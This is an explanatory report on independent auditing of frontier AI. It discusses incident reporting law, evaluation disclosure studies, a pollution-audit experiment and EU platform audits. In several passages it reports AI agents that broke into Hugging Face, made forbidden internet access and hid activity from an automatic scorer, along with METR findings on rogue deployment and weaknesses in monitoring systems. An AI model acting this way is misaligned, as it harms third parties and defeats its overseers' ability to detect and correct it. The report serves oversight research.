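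Some critics argued that no other industry would call such an investigation independent. They compared it with the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigations of air crashes. The board can subpoena records and chooses its own questions. Aircraft manufacturers give it technical help, but they cannot remove passages from its reports.

The comparison with accident investigation matters most for the questions that the agreement excluded. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but had hardly discussed OpenAI's organisational failures. He thought it was still unclear what the company knew and when. OpenAI says that in late May one of its teams noticed that an agent was using the message board, and also noticed some forbidden internet access. The leaders who responded to a related security problem in early July did not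 understand how significant this activity was. An accident investigator would want to interview both groups and read their messages, but in this case the public has only the company's account.

METR called the exercise an excellent precedent. OpenAI let outsiders in while its own inquiry was still under way, shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts and supplied more data when the first batch was inadequate. Platformer noted that OpenAI had no obligation to make this much detail public. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) warns that companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. This supports METR's fear of discouraging companies from coming forward. It is also a reason not to depend on voluntary disclosure, and Arnold and Llerena want the authorities to have investigative powers.

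OpenAI set a good precedent on data but a poor one on scope and editing. Other companies may well copy the limits along with the access, and could cite this case to justify a list of seven questions. Investigators with legal powers would not need an invitation, but they would still need people able to make sense of 1,300 enormous transcripts. A government investigator would probably have had to rely on AI models too.

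### Why California did not require a report

California's AI transparency law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the break-in "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports.

The law lists four kinds of incident. Three require actual harm, which at the top of the range means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over a billion dollars in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. It applies only if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour and demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

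KQED read the exception for evaluations as covering OpenAI's tests. The lawyers Arnold and Llerena thought it arguably did not, because OpenAI had designed the tests to measure hacking in a controlled environment, not to provoke deception or an attack on a real company. They expected the condition about catastrophic risk to be the hardest to meet.

When they wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The outside investigation later found that the agents had tried to hide it, mainly from an automatic scorer. Under a rule like this, an event may need to be investigated before the company knows whether it must report it, even though the event itself should prompt the investigation. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

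Even if the law had applied, its reporting deadline would have been a problem. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, so its report would have been due by 4 August, 11 days before the outside researchers received the transcripts that revealed the falsified records.

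## What evaluation reports disclose, and how companies responded to them

The outside report on the Hugging Face break-in influenced the company it examined, but most evaluators of frontier models have no say in how developers respond to their published reports.

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Casper, Singh, Kamachee and Raedler, November 2026) examines what developers did. The Belfer Center is a research centre at Harvard University, and Stephen Casper also led the paper arguing that auditors need more than black-box access. The four researchers collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models, which the researchers narrowed down:

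- They classed 211 as adverse. These were empirical findings about an identifiable model or developer, and they described a possible safety hazard as frontier developers' own public safety frameworks define one.
- They judged that 179 findings met criteria for significant risk, which they had set in advance.
- For 154 of the 179, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

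A response counted only if the company had publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and had explicitly attributed it to the evaluation. Suppose outside testers find a jailbreak, as AISI did with GPT-5.5. A reply that the developer is always strengthening its safeguards wouldn't count, because it names no specific mitigation. Announcing a retrained filter without mentioning the testers' work presumably wouldn't count either.

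Using the developers' own frameworks was a good choice, since a company can't easily dismiss a hazard that its own policy describes. The classification still required judgement, especially about whether a response was proportionate, and another team might have classified some responses differently. But the result is so lopsided that moderate disagreements would not change it much. If the researchers had wrongly rejected 20 responses, the figure would still be 75%.

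They also looked for effects on policy and documented some uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%). Only one case involved binding action. Governments tend to act slowly, and the latest findings were only about three months old when the study came out, so both results may improve a little with time.

### Fixes that nobody announces

The 86% is the share of the 179 dangerous faults without a fix publicly credited to the finder, so it doesn't show how many faults companies left unfixed. If companies had fixed 100 of the faults and publicly credited the finder for 25 of them, the figure would be 86%. It would also be 86% if they had fixed only those 25.

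Companies have some good reasons to fix a fault quietly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sets out three disclosure tiers for biological safety tests in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. It puts specific vulnerabilities in the most private tier and "high-level model enhancements" in the middle one, which is for trusted networks. If those enhancements include fixes, a company could follow this guidance and still be counted as unresponsive. A company may also have found the fault before the outsiders did, or have replaced the model before the report appeared.

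The sample may also be skewed. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that AISI had tested more than 30 models and had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. If AISI reports a fault privately and the company fixes it, the Belfer Center's count misses it unless someone publishes the finding. That would make companies look less responsive than they are. But companies that can block publication have the most reason to block findings they don't intend to act on, which would make them look more responsive than they are.

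Some of the 25 documented responses may not have worked, because the definition requires a mitigation but not evidence that it was effective. The study therefore doesn't show how many of the faults remain. Someone who reads about a significant hazard in a published evaluation can find out what the company did about it in only about one case in seven. The Belfer Center researchers conclude that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in ways outsiders can attribute and verify.

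This is still a serious failing. The need for secrecy can justify withholding the wording of a jailbreak, but seldom the fact that AISI reported one in April and the company fixed it in May. That information would help a hospital choosing a chatbot and give an attacker very little.

### What the reports leave out

A company can also dismiss a finding more easily if the report doesn't explain how the evaluators reached it. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025 on how thoroughly each one described its own background. A report got 2 points for a comprehensive account of a feature, 1 for a minimal one and 0 for none. The score measured only disclosure, so a report that admitted and justified having no outside review could earn full marks for review.

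Thirteen of the reports came from developers. The last column gives the average for the other seven, which came from METR, Apollo Research and government institutes.

| Feature | What a full account would include | All 20 reports | Seven outside reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | What the evaluators tested, for what purpose, and when the result will expire | 1.25 | 1.43 |
| Method | The set-up, and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 | 1.14 |
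| Review | Who checked the work, and how to report an error | 1.10 | 1.43 |
| Auditors | Their expertise and background | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Access and resources | Level of access, computing power, time and funding | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Integrity | How the company chose and paid the auditors, and any conflicts of interest | 0.15 | 0 |

The outside evaluators described their tests reasonably well but did not explain how they came to run them. Only three reports scored any points for integrity. All three were developers' own reports, and they mostly disclosed the contracts of people hired to provide a human comparison, not those of the evaluators.

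Only 7 of the 20 reports specified what access or resources the evaluators had, and the experiments with planted flaws showed how much these matter. None listed what would make its results obsolete, such as further training or a change to the product. A reader could therefore apply a two-year-old clean result to a system whose safeguards have since changed, with no warning in the report.

Evaluators were under little pressure to disclose more. Of the 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues also examined, only eight called for information about the integrity of the evaluation process, and only two for information about the auditor's access and resources. Some of the ten experts they interviewed pointed out that outside evaluators can access proprietary models only with the developer's consent, which makes it awkward to insist on publishing the terms. Longer reports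 also take time that small evaluators may reasonably prefer to spend on testing, but about a paragraph is enough to state the dates, the type of access and who paid.

### Tests for chemical and biological weapons

The technical side of a report can also be incomplete. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Three of them then applied it to developers' own reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models are long out of date, but their reports were among the most detailed of their time.

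*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) found that at least one report at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria. The reports met far fewer criteria for individual tests. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test but only 8 of 22 for another, and Google's met no more than 5 of 19 for any test.

Some omissions could mislead a careful reader. OpenAI tested its models on troubleshooting virology experiments, using a version of the test in which the model picks a single correct answer. On this version, o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which made the test, later gave both models a harder version in which they had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier version had probably hidden real progress in a dangerous skill. OpenAI could not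 have followed SecureBio's recommended method, which came out after OpenAI's report, but OpenAI could have warned readers that the easier format might hide a difference.

Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other sources, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison favors the model on the virology test, because the experts had taken a harder version. Even so, readers would have learned more about the danger from a rough comparison with experts than from Gemini's improvement over earlier models.

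None of the three reports met the remaining seven criteria. None gave an example question, so nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether its 33 private questions about bioweapons tested memory or planning. The reports also didn't fully describe how the testers had tried to draw out the model's best performance, or specify what results would have changed the company's conclusion.

That last omission lets a company decide what a score means after seeing it, so it can explain away an evaluator's alarming results without breaking any promise. If the company says in advance that a certain score would make it add safeguards, outsiders can hold it to that.

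Reed and colleagues suggest that companies show sensitive details to an outside body, which would then state publicly whether the testing followed good practice. This is a sensible compromise because, although readers would have to trust that body, at present they usually have only the company's word.

### Reporting since then

Some outside reports have become much more informative. METR disclosed in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol that it had a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI had the right to approve the text. SecureBio states in its 2026 report on GPT-5.5 that it tested two pre-release versions from 2 to 9 April with the biological content filter switched off. Readers can tell from this one statement that the evaluators had about a week, that OpenAI might have changed the model afterwards, and that the scores describe the model without one of its main safeguards.

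These good examples are far from typical. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template. Where developers and outsiders had both reported a result, the outsiders had disclosed 16.6% of these settings and the developers none.

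Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, so readers had nothing to check it against. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time. Most of this data concerns ordinary benchmarks, not safety audits, and the researchers collected it automatically, so they may have missed some details that developers published elsewhere. Even so, the disagreement is a good reason not to rely on a single unexplained score.

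Many developers publish no safety results. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, an index of 30 AI agents found no data from third-party testing for 23 of them. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. It found published safety results for 31, only nine of which had results by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have tested the others privately. The Belfer Center's method can't capture this lack of disclosure, because a developer has no findings to ignore if no outsider has publicly evaluated its model.

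### From a finding to a fix

Suppose the pharmacist reports that the medicines chatbot sometimes tells patients to take methotrexate every day. Somebody has to be responsible for fixing it. The app's maker could add a filter rule, and the model's developer could retrain the model, but each might reasonably wait for the other. If only the app's maker acts, other apps built on the same model may still give the dangerous advice.

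Longpre and Appel say in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) that researchers often report a flaw to only one developer even when it affects several, or don't report it at all. They propose a standard report form and a coordination centre that would pass each report to every affected company. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) adds that each company should receive the findings about its own system without any other company's trade secrets, and that an oversight body should receive everything, so that somebody besides the company knows what needs correcting.

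The company also needs a deadline. At about 1,000 dangerous replies a day, a month's delay means 30,000 more. Retraining a model may well take a month, but the app's maker could start referring all methotrexate questions to a pharmacist the same day. A short deadline for a stopgap and a longer one for the repair would make sense. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that evaluators recommend a period for remediation and later assess whether the developer has dealt with the problem.

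That later assessment has to be bigger than the original test. Even if nobody had fixed anything, there would be about a 5% chance that another 300 methotrexate questions would all get safe replies. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate has fallen at least tenfold, the pharmacist would need about 3,000 safe replies in a row. Reading them at the pace of the clinician in the English medication study would take nearly two years. But now that she knows the fault, she can use a program to search the replies for daily doses and read only the doubtful ones herself.

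The retest should use new questions, so that the company can't have trained the model on them. It should also include harmless questions, since a chatbot that refuses to discuss methotrexate would pass the safety test but be useless to patients who take it. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research group FAR.AI, argues that companies should report results from before and after adding safeguards. With only the later result, readers can't tell how much of the model's safety depends on a filter that an attacker might get around.

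The proposal for verification organisations would require a public statement of what the evaluation covered, its overall result and its limitations. Cotra (2026) goes further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra, who took part in the Hugging Face investigation, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Without such methods, an auditor's verdict is worth little unless the evidence behind it is available. A short statement would probably be enough for the methotrexate fault, but a verdict that a model won't sabotage its developer needs much more support.

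The terms of an audit can keep its findings from the public. Some agreements could include an exit clause that lets the developer stop publication. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that readers may then learn only that a review took place. Such a clause might persuade a reluctant company to let evaluators in, but it would suppress the findings that most need a public response. More than 100 signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) want evaluators to keep full editorial control.

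New York's hiring-law review is a useful precedent, even though it examined a city department rather than a company. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's published recommendations and refused two, so anyone can now ask whether it has carried out the ones it accepted and press it about the ones it refused. AI companies could respond to outside findings in the same way without being legally required to. For the chatbot, the entry would need only the date of the pharmacist's report, the company responsible, the date of the repair and the result of the 3,000 new questions.

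## Who chooses and pays the auditor: the Gujarat pollution-audit experiment

A company can ignore an audit report it dislikes. If it also chooses and pays the auditor, it may never receive one, because a strict auditor will lose customers to a lenient one. This can happen without bribery if auditors notice which reports bring repeat business.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured the effect of this conflict of interest in a two-year experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Earlier evidence was harder to interpret. Credit rating agencies, for example, often take fees from the companies whose investments they rate. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2012) noted in a draft of the same paper that Standard & Poor's gave its top rating to many bundles of loans between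 2005 and 2007, and that 80% of these had fallen below investment grade by mid-2009. The agency may have inflated its ratings to please its customers, or it may have honestly failed to foresee the financial crisis. An experiment can separate these explanations by changing who chooses and pays the auditor for some audits and leaving the rest unchanged.

### The usual system

Gujarat's High Court created the audits in 1996 because government inspections were failing to control pollution. Plants likely to pollute heavily had to hire an audit firm every year. The firm's team visited three times, for about a day each time, measured the plant's pollution and sent a report to the state regulator.

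The system had strict safeguards on paper, but the regulator's review of auditors was mostly a formality. The regulator had to certify each four-person team and renew the certificate every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. A plant that broke the pollution limits risked closure, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

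Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees. The average was about 24,000. About 80% of the plants made textiles, and a thorough audit of a textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors must have skipped some of the work. Many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their audit business to concentrate on consulting.

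### The reformed system

The researchers worked with the regulator in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They assigned half of 633 plants to a new system at random, then removed plants that turned out not to need an audit. This left 473, of which 49.2% were in the new system. It had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, and nothing from the plant.
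3. An independent agency made unannounced visits to a random sample of plants and measured the same pollutants at the same places as the auditor. The researchers called these visits backchecks. Auditors knew how likely a backcheck was, but not when one would happen.
4. At the start of the second year, the researchers told auditors that their pay would now depend on how closely their readings matched the backchecks.

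The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The agency also backchecked a sample of these plants in the final season. At the end of the experiment, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups.

### False reports and pollution

Auditors in the usual system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but the true figure was 59%, according to *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network behind the trial. Since only 41% of plants were within the limit, more than half of the 93% that auditors reported as clean must have exceeded it. Auditors also placed nearly three-quarters of plants just below the limit, but the backchecks found only 19% there. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one just below the limit, because a much lower one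 could look suspicious.

Across all pollutants, an audit in the usual system was 29 percentage points more likely than a backcheck to show a plant within the limit. The reform cut this gap by 23 points, or about 80%. By the end, the average reading in the reformed system was no longer significantly lower than the average backcheck reading.

The gap between auditors' reports and surprise backchecks almost vanished in one of the two groups. If plants had cleaned up for the auditor's visit but not for the backcheck, honest auditors would have looked dishonest in both groups. Duflo and colleagues also found the improvement when they compared the same auditors' work in the two systems, so the arrangement mattered more than the auditors' characters.

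Plants in the reformed system cut their pollution by 28%, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The reductions came from the worst water polluters, which had the most reason to fear expensive penalties. More truthful reports probably reduced pollution because a regulator with the power to close plants was reading them. In most countries, no regulator with similar power reads the reports of frontier model evaluators. The Belfer Center's count of unanswered findings suggests that honest auditors alone would not be enough.

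Auditors still filed false reports after the reform, and they filed more of them about the pollutants for which a plant could expect the heaviest penalties.

### Which part of the reform worked?

The trial tested random assignment, central payment and backchecks as a package. No group of plants had randomly assigned auditors without backchecks, or backchecks on auditors the plants had chosen themselves. A government that adopted only the cheapest part would therefore have no evidence from Gujarat that it works alone.

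The experiment added performance pay a year after the other reforms, and Duflo and colleagues concluded that it made auditors even more truthful. The evidence for this is weaker than for the main result because it compares different periods rather than randomly chosen groups. Auditors might also have improved in the second year because they had learned how thorough the backchecks were.

The parts probably reinforce each other. Suppose a lenient report keeps a client worth 24,000 rupees a year, one audit in 20 gets a backcheck, and being caught costs the auditor 200,000 rupees. Lying then costs the auditor 10,000 rupees on average, less than the client is worth. If the plant can't choose its auditor, lying no longer helps the auditor keep the client, and the same backchecks may be enough to deter it. But without any backchecks, an assigned auditor could save money by inventing the readings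 without visiting the plant.

The trial showed that Gujarat's existing safeguards of certification, workload limits and compulsory rotation had not kept auditors honest while plants could still choose them. After three years a plant had to find a new audit firm, but it could choose another lenient one, so every firm still had a reason to be known as lenient. People who propose rotation for AI auditors should also say who would choose the next one.

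### How far the result applies to AI

Duflo and colleagues warned that their findings might not hold in other countries or industries. In AI, the closest match to Gujarat's original audit system is probably New York City's hiring-tool law, under which employers choose and pay the auditor. An impact ratio can be checked like a pollution reading, because anyone with the data can recalculate it. The city could charge employers a levy, assign auditors at random and recalculate a sample of their results. This would address the conflict of interest and catch many careless arithmetic errors, but the ratio would still leave out age and disability.

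Many other AI harms have no agreed measure. METR could not settle on one time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the figure depended on how METR counted the model's cheating. A different figure from a second team would not have shown that METR was careless or dishonest. Doctors also disagree fairly often about AI's answers to health questions, so a backcheck by one doctor could contradict an honest colleague. If auditors' pay depended on agreeing with the backcheck, they would have a reason to guess what the checker would say, and might not report a fault that only they had noticed.

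A regulator could instead test auditors on systems with planted flaws and pay them partly by how many they found. This would reward skill and effort without requiring an agreed measure of every harm. But auditors might concentrate on flaws that are easy to plant, and it would be hard to disguise a test system as a company's new flagship model.

Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. Only a few groups can test a frontier model for deception or sabotage, and they have different specialities. Central payment could still work with a single qualified auditor, since the developer could not threaten to take its money elsewhere.

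The developer's control over access is a harder problem. The Gujarat agency could visit a plant and take its own samples, but nobody can independently test an unreleased model unless the developer provides it. The UK AI Security Institute is publicly funded, yet Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute the model.

### The EU's platform audits

The European Union's Digital Services Act has an arrangement similar to Gujarat's old one. Under Article 37, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must hire an independent auditor every year. The audits cover legal duties ranging from complaints procedures to recommender systems, the AI that decides which posts and videos people see. Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19, according to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic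 risk enforcement?*

These auditors do issue negative opinions. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that 19 of the 23 platforms and search engines audited in the second round received a negative overall opinion. But only 6% of the opinions on individual obligations were negative, and other evidence suggests that auditors avoided the hardest questions.

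Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found no place in EY's audit of Facebook where EY gave its own interpretation of the law. EY and Facebook's owner, Meta, had agreed that EY would not give legal opinions. Where the law was vague, EY cited Meta's definitions. For example, the law requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post obviously illegal content, which Meta defined as seven or more violations in a year. An audit like this can show that a company follows its own rules, but not that those rules satisfy the law.

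EY also stated in its YouTube report that it gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of the algorithms, because algorithms may be biased or imprecise. Holznagel points out that possible bias and imprecision are reasons to examine the algorithms.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. One of the duties it examines forbids platforms to show ads based on profiling to users they are reasonably certain are minors. EY wrote that it had validated YouTube's method of telling minors from adults "with reasonable accuracy", but published no accuracy figure. For Facebook, EY accepted the ages that users gave, so its audit would miss such ads shown to a 13-year-old who claimed to be 19.

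Nobody can backcheck "reasonable accuracy", but if EY had published a percentage, a second team could have checked it by testing the method on accounts whose owners' ages the team knew. Gujarat's reports were easier to check because they had to contain measurements.

TikTok's auditor, KPMG, admitted that it lacked the evidence to judge whether users' settings had properly changed their recommendations throughout the year, and it reached a negative conclusion. Solarova and colleagues noticed that auditors who admitted such limits gave negative conclusions, while unsupported claims about other platforms received positive ones. They read only four reports, without the confidential annexes, so the pattern may not hold generally. If it does, platforms have an incentive to choose auditors who admit fewer limits.

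More practical testing could expose faults that documents don't show. Solarova and colleagues cite a study of TikTok's explanations for its recommendations. For 34% of the videos shown to accounts that had never commented on anything, TikTok said the user had commented on similar videos. An auditor who checked only that an explanation appeared would not have noticed that it was false.

#### What happened to a strict auditor

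An industry group that includes the large accounting firms advises auditors to withhold their conclusions in many cases where the European Commission is already investigating a platform, because the Commission might have evidence that the auditor hasn't seen. EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's obligations for this reason. Holznagel finds no legal basis for these omissions, which occur where an independent opinion would be especially useful.

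FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, gave its opinions anyway. It was the only auditor to issue negative opinions on how a platform had assessed and reduced the wider risks of its service. In one case, X said it had separately assessed the risks from its use of data but failed to produce the assessment. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these risks, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. Albert reports that X then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the industry group, and that BDO gave no opinion on the matters under investigation. According to KPMG, X received no negative opinions on individual obligations in the second round.

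X may have had other reasons for switching auditors, and only one other platform from the first round, AliExpress, also switched. But X's switch is what one would expect given the conflict of interest, and other auditors will have noticed it.

Across all platforms, the share of negative opinions on individual obligations fell from 11% to 6% between the two rounds. For recommender systems, the share had been between 13% and 25%, depending on the obligation, and fell to zero. KPMG, which sells these audits, calls the overall trend a steady improvement. Arning's *Latest DSA Risk Assessment Reports Are 'Copy & Paste'* describes a study by two civil-society groups that compared the platforms' own risk assessments over the same period and found no relevant progress. Negative opinions may have fallen because the platforms complied better or because the auditors became more lenient. Backchecks could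 have distinguished between these explanations, as they did in Gujarat.

### Evaluators who refuse payment

METR avoids the usual conflict of interest by refusing payment from the companies whose models it tests. It relies on donations, mostly from foundations and individuals, and on some public money. It does not accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It does accept what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models. METR uses these for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations, so a company that withdrew them could disrupt all of that work.

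A public fund could pay for this usage, but it could not secure access to an unreleased model if the developer refused. Of the 15 evaluation reports METR lists, 12 involved a partnership with the developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download. METR's fear of losing future invitations affected some of its judgement calls about the Hugging Face report, even though OpenAI paid no fee.

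| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who can check the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, usual system | The plant | The plant | The regulator, mostly as a formality |
| Gujarat, reformed system | The researchers, at random | A central pool | An independent agency, on a random sample |
| New York hiring tools | The employer | The employer | City officials, mainly from published reports |
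| EU platforms | The platform | The platform | The European Commission, through investigations |
| METR's partnerships | The developer and METR, by agreement | METR's donors, with free model use from developers | Only people to whom the developer gives access |

Ghanem and Al-Bander give their top grade for control of the auditor only if the auditor has enforceable access rights and someone other than the audited company appoints and pays it. The EU's platform auditors have a legal right to the relevant data, but the platforms they audit pay them. METR takes no fee but has no right of access. A good law could give auditors a right of access without having the audited company pay them.

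According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. The public may still treat its reports as audits, because often nothing better is available.

### Staff moves and social ties

Evaluators can also depend on AI companies through friendships, marriages and hopes of a future job. In September 2026, Axios reported that some White House officials and AI executives considered existing evaluators too close to the leading companies (Curi, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently left for METR.

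Critics also objected to evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The two complaints suggest opposite biases, which would not necessarily cancel out. An evaluator with friends at OpenAI might be too gentle with the company, while one who expects a catastrophe might be too quick to see signs of it.

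METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. The timing is a good answer to the charge that an investigator was married to a board member during the work, but it doesn't settle what should happen the next time METR examines OpenAI. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose any that remain in its reports. It could keep the investigator off that work, or name the connection at the front of the report. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) also describes a conflict-of-interest policy.

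AI companies and safety officials told Axios that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models. Both points are true, and a ban on hiring from the companies would probably make evaluations worse. But a shortage of experts only explains why the ties exist. It doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because an evaluator who hopes to work at Anthropic next year has a reason to be polite about the company now.

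The alternatives also have conflicts of interest. Consulting firms such as Booz Allen have fewer links to effective altruism, but they evaluate AI systems for paying clients. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies could review one another's models. Competitors would have the expertise, but each would benefit from finding fault with the others and learning their secrets.

In Gujarat, the same auditors behaved much better when plants no longer chose and paid them. That is some reason to change how auditors are chosen and paid before searching for auditors with no connections to the people they examine. But the trial changed auditors' financial incentives, not their friendships, and nobody has run a similar experiment on evaluators who used to work with the people they now examine.

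## What expert-led audits would require: assurance levels, embedded evaluators and laws

An independent auditor can still miss a fault for lack of time, access or skill. *Frontier AI Auditing* sorts audits of leading AI developers into four AI Assurance Levels, based on how much the auditor must accept without verifying.

### Four levels of assurance

In the table, an API is a connection that lets an auditor's software send questions to a model. A safety case is a company's written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Each level also includes all the access given at the levels before it.

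| Level | Length | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions of a model, with its written reasoning and with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Abilities that only skilled elicitation brings out; anything the company hides |
| 2, moderate | Several months or more | Grey-box access to the main systems; safety cases, incident records and samples of training logs; interviews with staff | Faults in systems the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs |
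| 3, high | Several years | White-box access to every model; authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that reaches the monitoring tools themselves |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records from the computing hardware; unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

A level 1 auditor might report that three weeks of tests found no sign that a model could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This auditor relies on the company's word for almost everything else, including whether customers will get the version that was tested. A level 2 auditor checks that the two versions match, reruns a sample of the company's own tests, and asks staff how they decide on releases in practice. These checks should expose carelessness or a company that reported only its best results, but not a model that the company never mentioned.

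At level 3, the auditor could look for such a model by checking how the company used its computing power. A company with 100,000 AI chips has 2.4 million chip-hours available each day. If its records account for only 2 million, the auditor can ask how the other 400,000 were used. A determined company could falsify those records, so at level 4 the hardware would produce logs that are hard to forge. The proposal compares level 4 to verifying an arms-control treaty, where each side has to allow for the possibility that the other is cheating.

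*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends level 1 now for frontier developers in general, and level 2 soon for the most advanced. In January 2026 it called level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible. Both depend on tools that are still experimental, such as cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model. Its rough guess was that level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, if large investments began soon.

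The assurance levels describe what an auditor has to work with, which is a poor guide to what the auditor will find. In the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game, specialists with considerable access misjudged most of the models. Nobody has measured how often an audit at each level would find a planted flaw, so "moderate assurance" does not correspond to a known chance of success.

### A trial at four companies

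For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. A test before public release can come too late to answer this question, because a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it.

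Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning, and shared confidential information about how it used and monitored its agents. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved what METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report on all four. METR organised the evidence into means (what harm agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would stop them).

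METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. It expected their ability to do so to grow substantially within months. The warning was reasonable, since by July hundreds of OpenAI's agents were cooperating on a break-in without the company's knowledge.

Short exercises by one or two experts also found faults. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In another three-week exercise, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee found vulnerabilities at OpenAI. Both companies had presumably looked for vulnerabilities already, though neither exercise shows how many remain.

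The four companies could not veto the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. But any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. If one did, the published findings may make the industry look safer than it is.

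METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main question, which is reasonable. Its decision to avoid inviting comparisons between the companies is harder to justify, since a regulator would want to know whose safeguards were worst.

### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow the growth of its models' abilities. He proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies so that others could verify the slowdown. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that evaluators at Anthropic would get access comparable to its own risk teams' and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding just because it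 was unfavourable.

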